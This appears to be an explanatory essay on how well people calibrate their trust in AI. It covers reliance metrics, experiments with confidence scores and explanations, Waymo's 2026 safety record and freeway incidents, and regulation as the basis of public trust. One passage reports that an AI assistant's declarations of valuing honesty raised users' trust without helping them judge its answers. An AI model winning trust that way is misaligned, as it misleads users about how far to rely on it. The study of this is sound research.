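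A single balance may also be the wrong way to represent distrust. *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* (Duenas-Cid and Calzati, 2023) reviews arguments for treating trust and distrust as separate, each with its own causes. On one account, trust can rest on just a lack of evidence against someone, while a few well-aimed pieces of information can create distrust. For example, a patient might use a hospital's booking system for years without thinking about it, then become wary as soon as they read that the hospital has sold appointment records.

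The formula distinguishes distrust from having little confidence either way. Someone who has seen 20 failures and no successes has an estimated trust of 0.05 and a narrow curve, while someone with no evidence has a flat curve. But one number cannot describe a patient who trusts the booking system to find appointments but not to protect her records. Her trust has to be modelled with a separate tally for each, which is what specificity means in this model. Even separate tallies would not adequately describe people who have both strong trust and strong distrust about the same matter.

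### When trust resists the evidence

To calibrate trust, people have to let bad evidence lower it. The high-trust couples who were most positive after recalling a disappointment seem to have done something closer to the opposite, but their trust may still have been calibrated. They already knew about the disappointment, so remembering it gave them no new information. Partners also rated each other, so the ratings may have been higher partly because people who had just remembered a hurt behaved more kindly.

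Trust can also reasonably be slow to change after a long good record. If Anna's husband forgets one promise after keeping 500, her trust should barely change. But it is a problem if she also explains away the second, the tenth and the fiftieth, so that none of them ever counts against him.

Trust can also affect how people remember the experiences it is based on. *Trust and Biased Memory of Transgressions in Romantic Relationships* reports that, in new couples, people with more trust remembered their partner's past offences as fewer, less serious and less consequential, even after the researchers accounted for their initial reports. If Ruth had the same tendency and forgot one of her two late deliveries, her trust in the app would rise from 0.86 to 0.90 without any improvement in the service.

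Hard tests can have a similar effect. In *Trust and responsiveness in strain-test situations*, researchers observed discussions in which one partner asked the other to make a sacrifice. Among those who asked, people with high trust reported larger increases in trust after more threatening discussions. Getting through a difficult conversation may be good evidence that a partner cares, or people who were already trusting may have been looking for reassurance and found it.

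People with medium trust can make the opposite error. Those who question the motives behind every kindness hold favorable evidence to such a high standard that their trust cannot easily rise, even if their partner deserves it. Busy people may find it hard to correct either error. In research that Rempel describes, people often acted on "impulsive" trust, an intuitive feeling of safety, when they had little working memory to spare. Ruth is more likely to go by her general feeling about the app if she is reordering tablets with a crying child on her lap.

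Interpreting things generously can help keep a good marriage going, but it is a poor way to judge a machine. A partner who feels trusted may try harder to deserve that trust, so trust that starts out too high may become accurate. A pharmacy app will not deliver tablets any faster because Ruth thinks well of it, and its makers might even put less effort into fixing faults if customers excuse them.

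### Waymo in November 2026

In November 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gave the public strong reasons both for and against trusting its cars. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported for Fortune that the company had counted 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injuries or worse. Waymo equates the 95% reduction to 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

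A company's figures about its own product deserve some caution, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found similar results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

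On the negative side, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026.

Waymo also issued two recalls on the same day, Rivers (2026) reported for Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Each apparently covered all 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had recorded eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. As of 30 November, it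 had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

In a single tally of all this, the bad news would barely lower trust. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so it gave roughly three million between 1 October and 9 November. Eleven incidents among those rides would leave estimated trust above 0.9999, even if each incident counted five times.

But the crash figures cover only surface streets. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers there, and Teoh and colleagues left freeways out because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the period they studied. Estimating how well the cars handle closed freeway lanes would require knowing how often they came across one and how often they stayed out of it, which can't be worked out from total miles and rides. The hundreds of millions of miles are therefore good evidence about city streets but very weak evidence about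 roadworks on Route 101.

Similar incidents had also happened before. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes an earlier recall of 3,871 cars after several had driven into closed freeway lanes or onto closed ramps in April. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents before that recall. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The new incidents are therefore a reason to doubt the company's ability to fix this fault, as well as the cars themselves. Waymo's quick fix for the police signals counts in its favour.

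The company's motives are harder to judge. A nationwide pause costs Waymo money, and giving something up can be a sign of good intentions, as it is between partners. But Waymo paused only after California had acted, which makes the pause weaker evidence. Waymo also voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which other companies do not, according to IIHS. Without that mileage, the researchers could not have calculated its crash rate.

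Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In one, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in the other, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had hit. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the IIHS study by urging people to judge the technology on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reported. This is good advice about crash rates on city streets, but it would have been bad advice about freeway closures, where a handful of incidents were more informative than all those miles.

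A passenger in Phoenix who refuses a ride across town because of the freeway ban probably trusts Waymo too little, while someone who cites the 82% figure as a reason to let the cars back onto freeways trusts it too much. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that people expect the cars to work perfectly but should not. He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about what the cars cannot do.

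Reimer also pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the older miles may come from a version of the car that no longer exists. The same will be true of the failures once Waymo has a remedy for closed lanes. Anyone keeping a tally would then have to restart much of the freeway count, and would have reason to start it below 1/2 because the changes Waymo made earlier in the year did not work.

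## How can we tell whether a user's trust is calibrated, and what improves it?

Counting the errors of a driverless taxi or a pharmacy app gives a fair idea of how much people should trust it. To measure how much they actually do, researchers either ask them or watch what they do with the system's outputs, and the two methods often give different results.

### Asking people and watching them

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular one dates from 2000 and has twelve statements, seven about trust and five about distrust. It was designed for automation, so researchers often reword it for AI, for example by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". They rarely check whether the reworded version still measures the same thing.

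Other researchers write their own questions. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, compared the most cited questionnaires about trust in robots and automation. They think a shared picture of trust is emerging, but they found that researchers had tested the questionnaires very unevenly and that their variety makes results hard to compare.

A trust score is also hard to interpret. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about paying by face. Participants watched a short video, responded to nine statements and chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". The researchers used these descriptions to interpret the scores. They argue that trust should usually be moderate to high, and that complete trust may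 be a sign of overtrust.

Complete trust is a reasonable warning sign, but nobody in these surveys tested the cameras, so we cannot tell from the scores alone whose trust was calibrated.

Other researchers watch behaviour instead. They give people a task with known answers, show them the AI's output and record whether they accept it. This measures reliance. The researchers know which outputs were wrong, but the tasks can be artificial. Of the 22 such experiments in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system.

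### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration error

People can make two mistakes with an output, and each has its own rate:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose Priya uses an app to identify 100 birds, and the app is right about 80 of them. She accepts 68 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Her under-reliance is the share of right answers she rejects (12/80, or 15%), and her over-reliance is the share of wrong answers she accepts (12/20, or 60%). Her overall acceptance rate of 80% matches the app's accuracy, even though she accepts most of its mistakes. Researchers who report only how often people agree with an AI would miss this.

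These rates can still mislead. If Priya already thought a bird was a goldfinch and the app said "goldfinch", she would have given that answer without the app. Most of the reviewed experiments therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's and let them change their minds. Researchers can then calculate two further rates:

- Relative AI reliance: when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the person switch to the AI's answer?
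- Relative self-reliance: when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the person keep their own answer?

However, asking people for their own answer first may change how much they rely on the AI. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites evidence that people over-rely less on AI advice if they have to commit to their own judgement before they see it. These experiments may therefore underestimate over-reliance in most apps, where people see the AI's answer straight away.

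Calibration error measures how far stated trust is from the truth. It requires people to say how likely they think each output is to be right. The researcher groups the outputs by stated trust and compares the trust in each group with the share of outputs that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (n_g / n) × |trust_g − accuracy_g|

Here n_g is the number of outputs in a group and n is the total number. Suppose Priya gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 48 of them (80%) are. She gives the other 40 a 50% chance, and 22 of them (55%) are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so her calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 points.

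### Two users with no calibration error

Zero calibration error does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. User A states 80% trust every time. User B states 95% trust in 80 cases, where the AI is right 76 times, and 20% trust in the other 20, where it is right 4 times. Both users have zero calibration error.

If A and B accept every output they trust above 50%, A accepts everything and so judges 80 cases correctly. B accepts 76 right outputs and rejects 16 wrong ones, and so judges 92 correctly. B does better because B's trust has higher resolution, meaning that it distinguishes between outputs that deserve more trust and those that deserve less.

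The table adds User C, who sorts the cases exactly as B does but is always certain.

| User | Stated trust | Calibration error | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% in all 100 cases | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| B | 95% in 80 cases, 20% in 20 | 0 | 20% | 5% | 92 |
| C | 100% in 80 cases, 0% in 20 | 8 points | 20% | 5% | 92 |

C has the worst calibration error but makes the same decisions as B, and better ones than A. The difference between B and C matters when accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one. If it did 30 times as much harm, a 95% chance of being right would not be high enough to accept an output without checking it. B would know to check such outputs, but C would see no reason to.

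The Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting, reflects both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between stated trust and the result, where a right output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A scores 0.16, B 0.07 and C 0.08.

### Why words and actions disagree

Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, measured both stated trust and reliance. They asked 160 people to estimate the calories in 15 dishes from photographs. For each dish, participants guessed, saw an AI assistant's guess with an explanation, and ticked a box if they thought the assistant could estimate the calories better than they could. They then chose whose answer to submit. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, and the top scorers could win a voucher.

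Reliance did not simply follow trust. In 28% to 41% of rounds, depending on the type of explanation, people chose the one they had not just rated as better. One participant thought the assistant was better at a dish but remembered that it had been wrong about a similar one, and did not want to lose points. Another wanted to see what would happen.

Self-confidence, which Lee and Moray studied in machine operators, also affects whether people accept an AI's advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that when students' first answers to a puzzle differed from an AI's, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% of the time for the most confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to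 reject advice they should have taken.

Questionnaires are limited because people may not distinguish trust from related judgements. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, participants rated their trust in each AI prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.93.

A study of calibration therefore needs ratings of individual outputs as well as a record of what people did with them.

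### Showing how confident the system is

One way to improve calibration is to show a confidence score with each output, so that people know when to be careful. Researchers have tried this for decades, with mixed results. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which confidence scores helped calibrate people's trust but were not enough to improve their decisions.

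*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason for one such failure. People accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations, as the designers intended. But they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence, so rejecting its answer did not help them find a better one. Confidence scores are most useful when people are good at the cases that are hard for the AI.

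Confidence scores also need to match how often the AI is right, and many AI systems are overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move on a screen for one second. An AI then stated which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. Each participant made 50 judgements and learned the result immediately after each one.

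Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. All of them were right half the time, but their confidence scores differed.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence scores that were too high or too low. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well.

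Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The person's baseline trust is b, and w is how strongly they respond to the stated confidence. Participants began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so when the AI's stated confidence was 50%, they gave it about a 65% chance of being right. When its stated confidence was 10%, they still gave it a 29% chance.

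After each result, people adjust b and w in proportion to how surprised they are. Suppose the AI states 50% confidence and turns out to be wrong. The person had expected a 65% chance that it was right, and a wrong answer counts as 0, so the surprise is −0.65. If they learn at a rate of 0.2, b falls by 0.13 to 0.47, and next time they will treat a stated 50% as about a 62% chance. Over many trials, these small corrections can undo a consistent bias.

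This is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy to learn. The scores were so informative that someone who used them perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and everyone got immediate feedback. Scores can be much less useful in other tasks. When Cohen and colleagues gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the AI often gave very high probabilities for wrong answers. People who saw these probabilities got 47% of the questions right, about the same as those who saw only the AI's answer.

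Putting uncertainty into words doesn't solve the problem either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that when an AI hedged its answers, people became more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, so they accepted fewer of them but were no more accurate.

### Explaining the output

Designers have also hoped that showing people an AI's reasons would help them spot its mistakes, but early results were discouraging. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a 2021 study found that making a model easier to interpret could increase overconfidence, while a 2023 study found that explanations helped when they revealed where the AI might fail. Most of this work came before AI systems could write fluent explanations of their own.

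Cohen and colleagues tested such explanations in three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students did puzzles that involved finding the missing piece in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either text written by the AI or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced its answer.

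Students' accuracy on the puzzles rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. After they read its explanation, accuracy was 49%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. The explanations did not help them catch the AI's errors. On puzzles where the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, students got 34% right both before and after reading its explanation. With only 27 students, the study could have missed a small benefit.

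In the second experiment, 100 students each solved ten puzzles, some with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Students without AI got 25% right, while the groups with AI got between 54% and 61%. Adding text, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no statistically significant difference. When the AI was wrong, students who read text explanations found the right answer least often, 16% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities. This difference could also be due to chance.

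The third experiment gave 80 other students LSAT questions, and here explanations by the AI helped a great deal.

| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
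| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI answered about 60% of these questions correctly, and only the group that read its explanations did better. The other three groups would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. The students who read explanations rejected fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones, which is what better calibration should achieve, but they still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

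Explanations may work better for the LSAT because a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a grid of shapes. But the two tasks also used different AI models, and the explanations themselves may have been better for the LSAT. Each LSAT group had only 20 students, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports less favourable results. An experiment with roughly 200 people compared two types of explanation with no explanation. Neither type changed how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. Participants without an explanation were, if anything, the most confident when the AI's advice was right, but the differences were tiny.

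So explanations are worth providing when people can use them to check the answer. Otherwise, they may only make people feel surer of it.

### Admitting limitations

An explanation can also describe a system's flaws. In the calorie experiment, Mehrotra and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation, each shown to 40 people. The baseline gave the source of the data and the calorie count. The "honesty" version began with a statement that honesty is important, then described how unsure the assistant was. The "transparency" version described how the assistant had reached its answer. The "fairness" version pointed out possible bias, for example that no chef had labelled the picture, or that everyone who labelled an Indian curry came from a Western country.

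The researchers counted trust as appropriate when people chose the answer of the estimator they believed was better, and that estimator was in fact at least as good as the other. This happened in 55% of rounds with fairness explanations, compared with 42% for the baseline, 43% for honesty and 41% for transparency.

Most of this apparent improvement came from people acting more consistently with their stated trust, rather than from making better choices. The measure leaves out rounds in which someone distrusted the assistant, chose its answer anyway and turned out to be right. If these and similar lucky choices are included, people chose an answer at least as good as the alternative in 77% of rounds with fairness explanations and 75% with the baseline.

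More worryingly, honesty explanations raised stated trust by about 8 points out of 100 compared with the baseline, but trust was appropriate about as often as without them. Trust also fell less when the assistant made mistakes. An AI that declares how much it values honesty can apparently gain trust without helping people judge its answers. However, these explanations were more than twice as long as the baseline, so the extra detail may explain some of the differences.

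*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested a plainer kind of warning. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK each judged an AI's predictions about 15 pictures of moles and other skin marks. Each picture came with a score for how likely the mark was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Those who estimated the AI's accuracy best could earn a bonus.

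Before they began, participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three showed either two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth also showed one of each, but demonstrated that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot, even though the skin was the same.

Only this last introduction reliably affected calibration, and mainly compared with the group that saw no examples. It affected ratings of individual predictions but not answers to a general trust questionnaire. Examples alone made little difference, whether they were flattering or unflattering.

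The effect was also small: the introductions accounted for about 3% of the variation in how well people's case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the particular set of 15 pictures accounted for about 31%. The researchers take the larger figure as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but part of it is arithmetic. Someone who states 70% trust every time will look well calibrated if the AI gets 70% of their set right and badly calibrated if it gets half right, whether or not they notice anything. The set of pictures explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings.

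People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases in the skin study, whereas it improved considerably in the dots experiment. The most likely reason is that participants in the skin study got no feedback on which predictions were right, so they could learn little about the AI's accuracy from experience. They also had fewer cases and a harder task.

### Making people stop and think

Some methods slow people down instead of giving them more information. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists interventions that improved reliance in the experiments it reviewed, including second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people engage with a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. Showing the AI's uncertainty and explaining which features it used had no clear effect. Overall, the review counts seven positive results, five negative and six without an explicit effect.

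Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, showed people reasons for the AI's answer when their trust in the AI was low, and reasons against the answer when their trust was high. In tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Adding forced pauses also reduced over-reliance.

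Adapting explanations to a user's trust makes sense because the same explanation can help someone who trusts the AI too little and harm someone who trusts it too much. But high trust may be warranted, and an argument against a correct answer could persuade people to reject it. The system therefore also needs some idea of how reliable each answer is.

A caseworker who has to work out every claim before seeing the AI's proposal would save very little time. Requiring this only for unusual claims and a random sample of routine ones would be more practical.

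### When the system changes or its errors stay hidden

Users need practice to calibrate their trust, and an update can make what they learned out of date. The dots experiment allows an estimate of the possible effect. The ideal user of the overconfident AI would have learned to reject answers with a score below about 75%, and would have judged 97% of answers correctly. If the makers then fixed the overconfidence so that the AI gave the standard scores, about half of its right answers would fall below the user's old cut-off. Until the user learned a new cut-off, they would judge only about 75% of answers correctly, even though the scores had improved.

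Users therefore need to know when and how a system has changed. A notice that "performance has improved" would not help this user, who needs to know that a score of 70% now means something different.

Updates can also make a system worse without anyone noticing, especially if errors are rare. Suppose an AI translator translates 99% of letters correctly, and an update reduces this to 97%. The error rate has tripled, but someone who carefully checks 50 letters has a 61% chance of finding no errors before the update and a 22% chance after it. One user can hardly tell the two versions apart, so the organisation has to collect results from many users or test each new version on the same set of letters.

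Calibrating trust is even harder when users cannot recognise errors. Suppose a charity uses an AI system to translate council letters into Somali, which its volunteers cannot read. Of every 100 translated letters, 20 contain a serious mistake, but the volunteers hear about only five, when a family misses an appointment or pays the wrong bill. If they judge the system by this experience, they will think it is right 95% of the time, which is 15 percentage points too high. More experience will not correct this, because they will keep counting unnoticed mistakes as successes.

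Asking the system to explain its translations might make matters worse, since the volunteers could not check the explanations either. The charity would do better to ask a Somali speaker to check 20 letters each month. With one letter in five containing a serious mistake, the chance of finding none would be about 1%. The charity should choose the letters at random, because the mistakes volunteers miss are often in letters that look normal to them.

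## Can people calibrate their trust in systems they neither choose nor see?

Operators in the pasteurisation plant could watch the milk, and the charity with the AI translator could ask a Somali speaker to check some letters. Many people affected by data-driven systems cannot make checks like these. Suppose Amira applies to rent a flat, and the letting agent uses software that scores applicants on their financial records. She gets an email saying the flat has gone to someone else. Nobody has told her about the score, so she has no reason to wonder whether it was right.

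User trust is the trust of people who knowingly work with a system, as the letting agent does. Public trust is the trust of people who are subject to systems, whether or not they use them. The same person can be in both positions. Amira was a user when she asked a chatbot to improve her application, and a member of the public when the agent's software scored it.

| What calibration requires | The letting agent | Amira |
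|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the system is in use | Bought it | Heard nothing about it |
| Feedback on its outputs | Sees whether accepted tenants pay their rent | Gets an email with no reasons |
| Some understanding of it | Has a manual and a supplier to ring | Has neither |
| A way to refuse it | Can ignore a score or change supplier | Can only try another agent, who may use the same software |

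Amira would learn little even if the agent told her about every score, because someone who applies for three flats has very few results to judge from. A single user of the AI translator has more, and even they could hardly tell whether an update had made it worse.

In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to describe the difference between the agent and Amira. People who make a decision take a risk, while people who have to live with other people's decisions face a danger. A possible accident at a nuclear power station is a risk for the government that runs it, but a danger for someone who lives just across the border. Luhmann linked trust only to risk, so on his view it makes no sense to expect people like Amira to trust AI.

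Lee and See's definition of trust is wider, since people can be uncertain and vulnerable without having chosen to be. But Luhmann's distinction still matters, because the agent can follow or ignore the score depending on how much she trusts it, while the software will score Amira whether she trusts it or not.

### From individual trust to visible institutions

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that members of the public "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". They start from a standard model of trust from research on people who work together. In this model, a person forms a belief about whether a colleague is able, well-meaning and principled, decides whether to accept the risk of depending on that colleague, and then acts. The results improve the original belief.

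According to Knowles and Richards, each stage fails for the public:

- **Belief:** People lack the expertise to assess an AI system, often do not know that they have met one, and could not keep up with the growing number of systems even if they did.
- **Decision:** People cannot weigh a risk they do not understand. Deciding whether AI is good for society is also a different kind of question from deciding whether to depend on a colleague for one task.
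- **Action:** People have no real choice about being subject to AI, so they cannot act on their decision.

The last failure also removes a way of correcting bad systems. If shoppers distrust a brand of kettle, they don't buy it and the maker loses money. Amira's distrust costs the software company nothing, because its customer is the letting agent.

Sociologists point out that people in modern societies depend on far too many strangers to assess each one. A patient does not look up a surgeon's exam results, because she assumes that someone has checked them and could stop the surgeon from practising. Knowles and Richards think that the public can trust AI only in this way. They call what the public would be trusting "AI-as-an-institution", which means the rules for AI and the people and resources that enforce them, but not the companies that make AI.

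Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they argue that an institution can earn trust only if people see three things working together. The first is signs that people understand, such as a doctor's white coat. The second is norms, which the institution reinforces by punishing those who break them. The third is the power to enforce those norms, with checks on whoever holds it. For tenant scoring, this might mean a certificate with an agreed meaning, published cases of companies that broke the rules, and an inspector who can demand records and ban a product. Amira would learn very little from the certificate if no company had ever lost it.

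Knowles and Richards also discuss "facework", the way an institution's representatives show that it deserves trust. Good facework includes announcing that inspectors have found a harmful system and withdrawn it. They count public explanations of how AI works as bad facework, because these imply that people have to understand a system to be safe from it. Amira could still challenge a decision in court, and they think such lawsuits would help develop the norms. But she mainly needs to know that someone competent has examined the software and could have stopped its use.

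Knowles and Richards argue that the public distrusts AI because it sees no guarantees, and that a poor understanding of the technology has little to do with it, but they have not tested this. A review by Everett and colleagues provides a little indirect support, reporting higher trust in AI in emerging economies such as Nigeria and India. They suggest that people there may trust their governments to regulate AI effectively, but warn that such comparisons between countries are hard to interpret.

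### Who checks the regulator?

Amira can't inspect the software or the regulator's work. If she trusts the software because a regulator approved it, her trust is calibrated only if her trust in the regulator is also calibrated. She could look for someone who checks the regulator, but then she would have to know whether to trust that person, and so on without end.

One reply is that institutions can check one another. Duenas-Cid and Calzati describe the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's view that trust needs some "institutionalized distrust", meaning people whose job is to verify and oversee. A tenants' charity can collect complaints about software that the regulator approved, a journalist can publish them, and a court can order the regulator to hand over its files. The public doesn't need to place blanket trust in any of them, because the others can expose its mistakes. This works less well if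 they all depend on the same information, for example if the only test results come from the software company.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) answer this more precisely in *Trust AI Regulation?*, using game theory. In their model, users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, companies decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Members of each group tend to copy whoever is doing best. Regulators receive funding when users adopt a system, and enforcement costs them money. The table uses simulation figures to show what a regulator earns per user when companies follow the rules.

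| Users' behaviour and cost of enforcement | Regulator who enforces | Regulator who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trust whatever the regulator does; cost 0.5 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 4 |
| Trust only if the regulator has a good record; cost 0.5 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 0 |
| Trust only if the regulator has a good record; cost 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0 |

If users trust every regulator, the lax ones earn more and the others copy them. Enforcing the rules is profitable when users trust only regulators with a good record, provided enforcement is cheap enough. Alalawi and colleagues also tried giving regulators a bonus for catching unsafe companies. In some simulations this produced a cycle: once companies behaved well, regulators had nobody to catch and stopped enforcing the rules, so companies became unsafe again.

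A small extension of the model suggests that not everyone has to be so discerning. Suppose some users trust any regulator, while the rest trust only those with a good record. A regulator that stops enforcing saves 0.5 per user but loses 4 for each discerning user, so it does better to enforce as long as more than one user in eight is discerning. If stopping saved 2 per user, more than half of users would have to be discerning.

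*Trust or Check?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model in which trusting a system means checking it less. If users trust fully, companies can shift more and more risk onto them. Companies could presumably do the same if people wanted to check but couldn't.

In the regulation model, users punish a lax regulator by refusing to adopt the system, but Amira cannot refuse. If software goes on scoring tenants whatever the regulator does, and the funding continues, the first row of the table applies and the regulator has no incentive to enforce the rules. Something else has to penalise failure, such as a court ruling or voters who blame the minister in charge. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators could help by telling people how effective regulators are.

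The regress is therefore less serious than it looks, but only if enough people can judge the regulator's record and have the power to act on what they find. Most people can then get by without judging the regulator themselves. The models show how this could work, but not that any real regulator is under such pressure.

### Can a machine be trusted at all?

In Annette Baier's view, people can rely on an alarm clock but cannot trust it, which would rule out trust in AI too. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Ordinary speakers seem to disagree. In a study cited by Everett and colleagues, people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

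The choice of word matters because people who treat a machine as trustworthy may also hold it responsible, and forget about those who built it or chose to use it. In a simulated drone-strike task that Everett and colleagues describe, people felt less responsible for their decisions when AI helped them. Similarly, a letting agent can tell Amira that "the computer" turned her down, although the agent decided to follow the score.

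Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, answer the objection with the "duality of trust", the idea that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Either can exist without the other. Someone may dislike a phone company's values and still use its phone because it has always worked, because the law limits what the company can do with their data, or because their employer insists.

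In Amira's case, the software company has to test its product properly, the letting agent has to use it fairly, and the regulator has to inspect it. But good intentions are not enough. Duenser and Douglas point out that systems that learn from data may behave in ways their developers did not expect. An honest company could sell a scoring system that wrongly rejects recent arrivals from abroad because the data contained few of them.

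### Six principles applied to a certified system

Suppose the regulator inspects and certifies the scoring software. Everett and colleagues organise research on trust in AI around six principles, which suggest how the public might respond.

| Principle | What it could mean for the certified software |
|---|---|
| People infer trustworthiness from cues | Applicants may ignore a sound certificate or believe a worthless one |
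| Trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct | Thousands of applications a month do not show that applicants trust the software |
| Trust concerns morality as well as performance | Applicants may believe the scores are accurate but object to the use of their bank records |
| Trust depends on the particular system | Trust in AI that reads medical scans says little about trust in tenant scoring |
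| Trust varies between people | The same certificate may reassure one applicant and worry another |
| Trust depends on people's motives | A landlord who benefits from quick decisions may trust the scores too easily |

The second principle matters most for systems that people cannot avoid. Everett and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the use of AI as evidence of public trust or acceptance. If every letting agent in a city used the software, all applicants would go through it, and the number of applications would be the same whether or not they trusted it.

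The sixth principle is a reason not to let users decide for the public. Everett and colleagues report that people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it, and that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves. The letting agent knows the software far better than Amira does, but Amira loses a home if the software makes a mistake.

Developers can also use certificates to deceive people. Everett and colleagues warn of "machine washing", in which developers use badges for trustworthy AI to win trust that their systems do not deserve, much as some companies exaggerate how green their products are.

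### Is calibration too much to ask?

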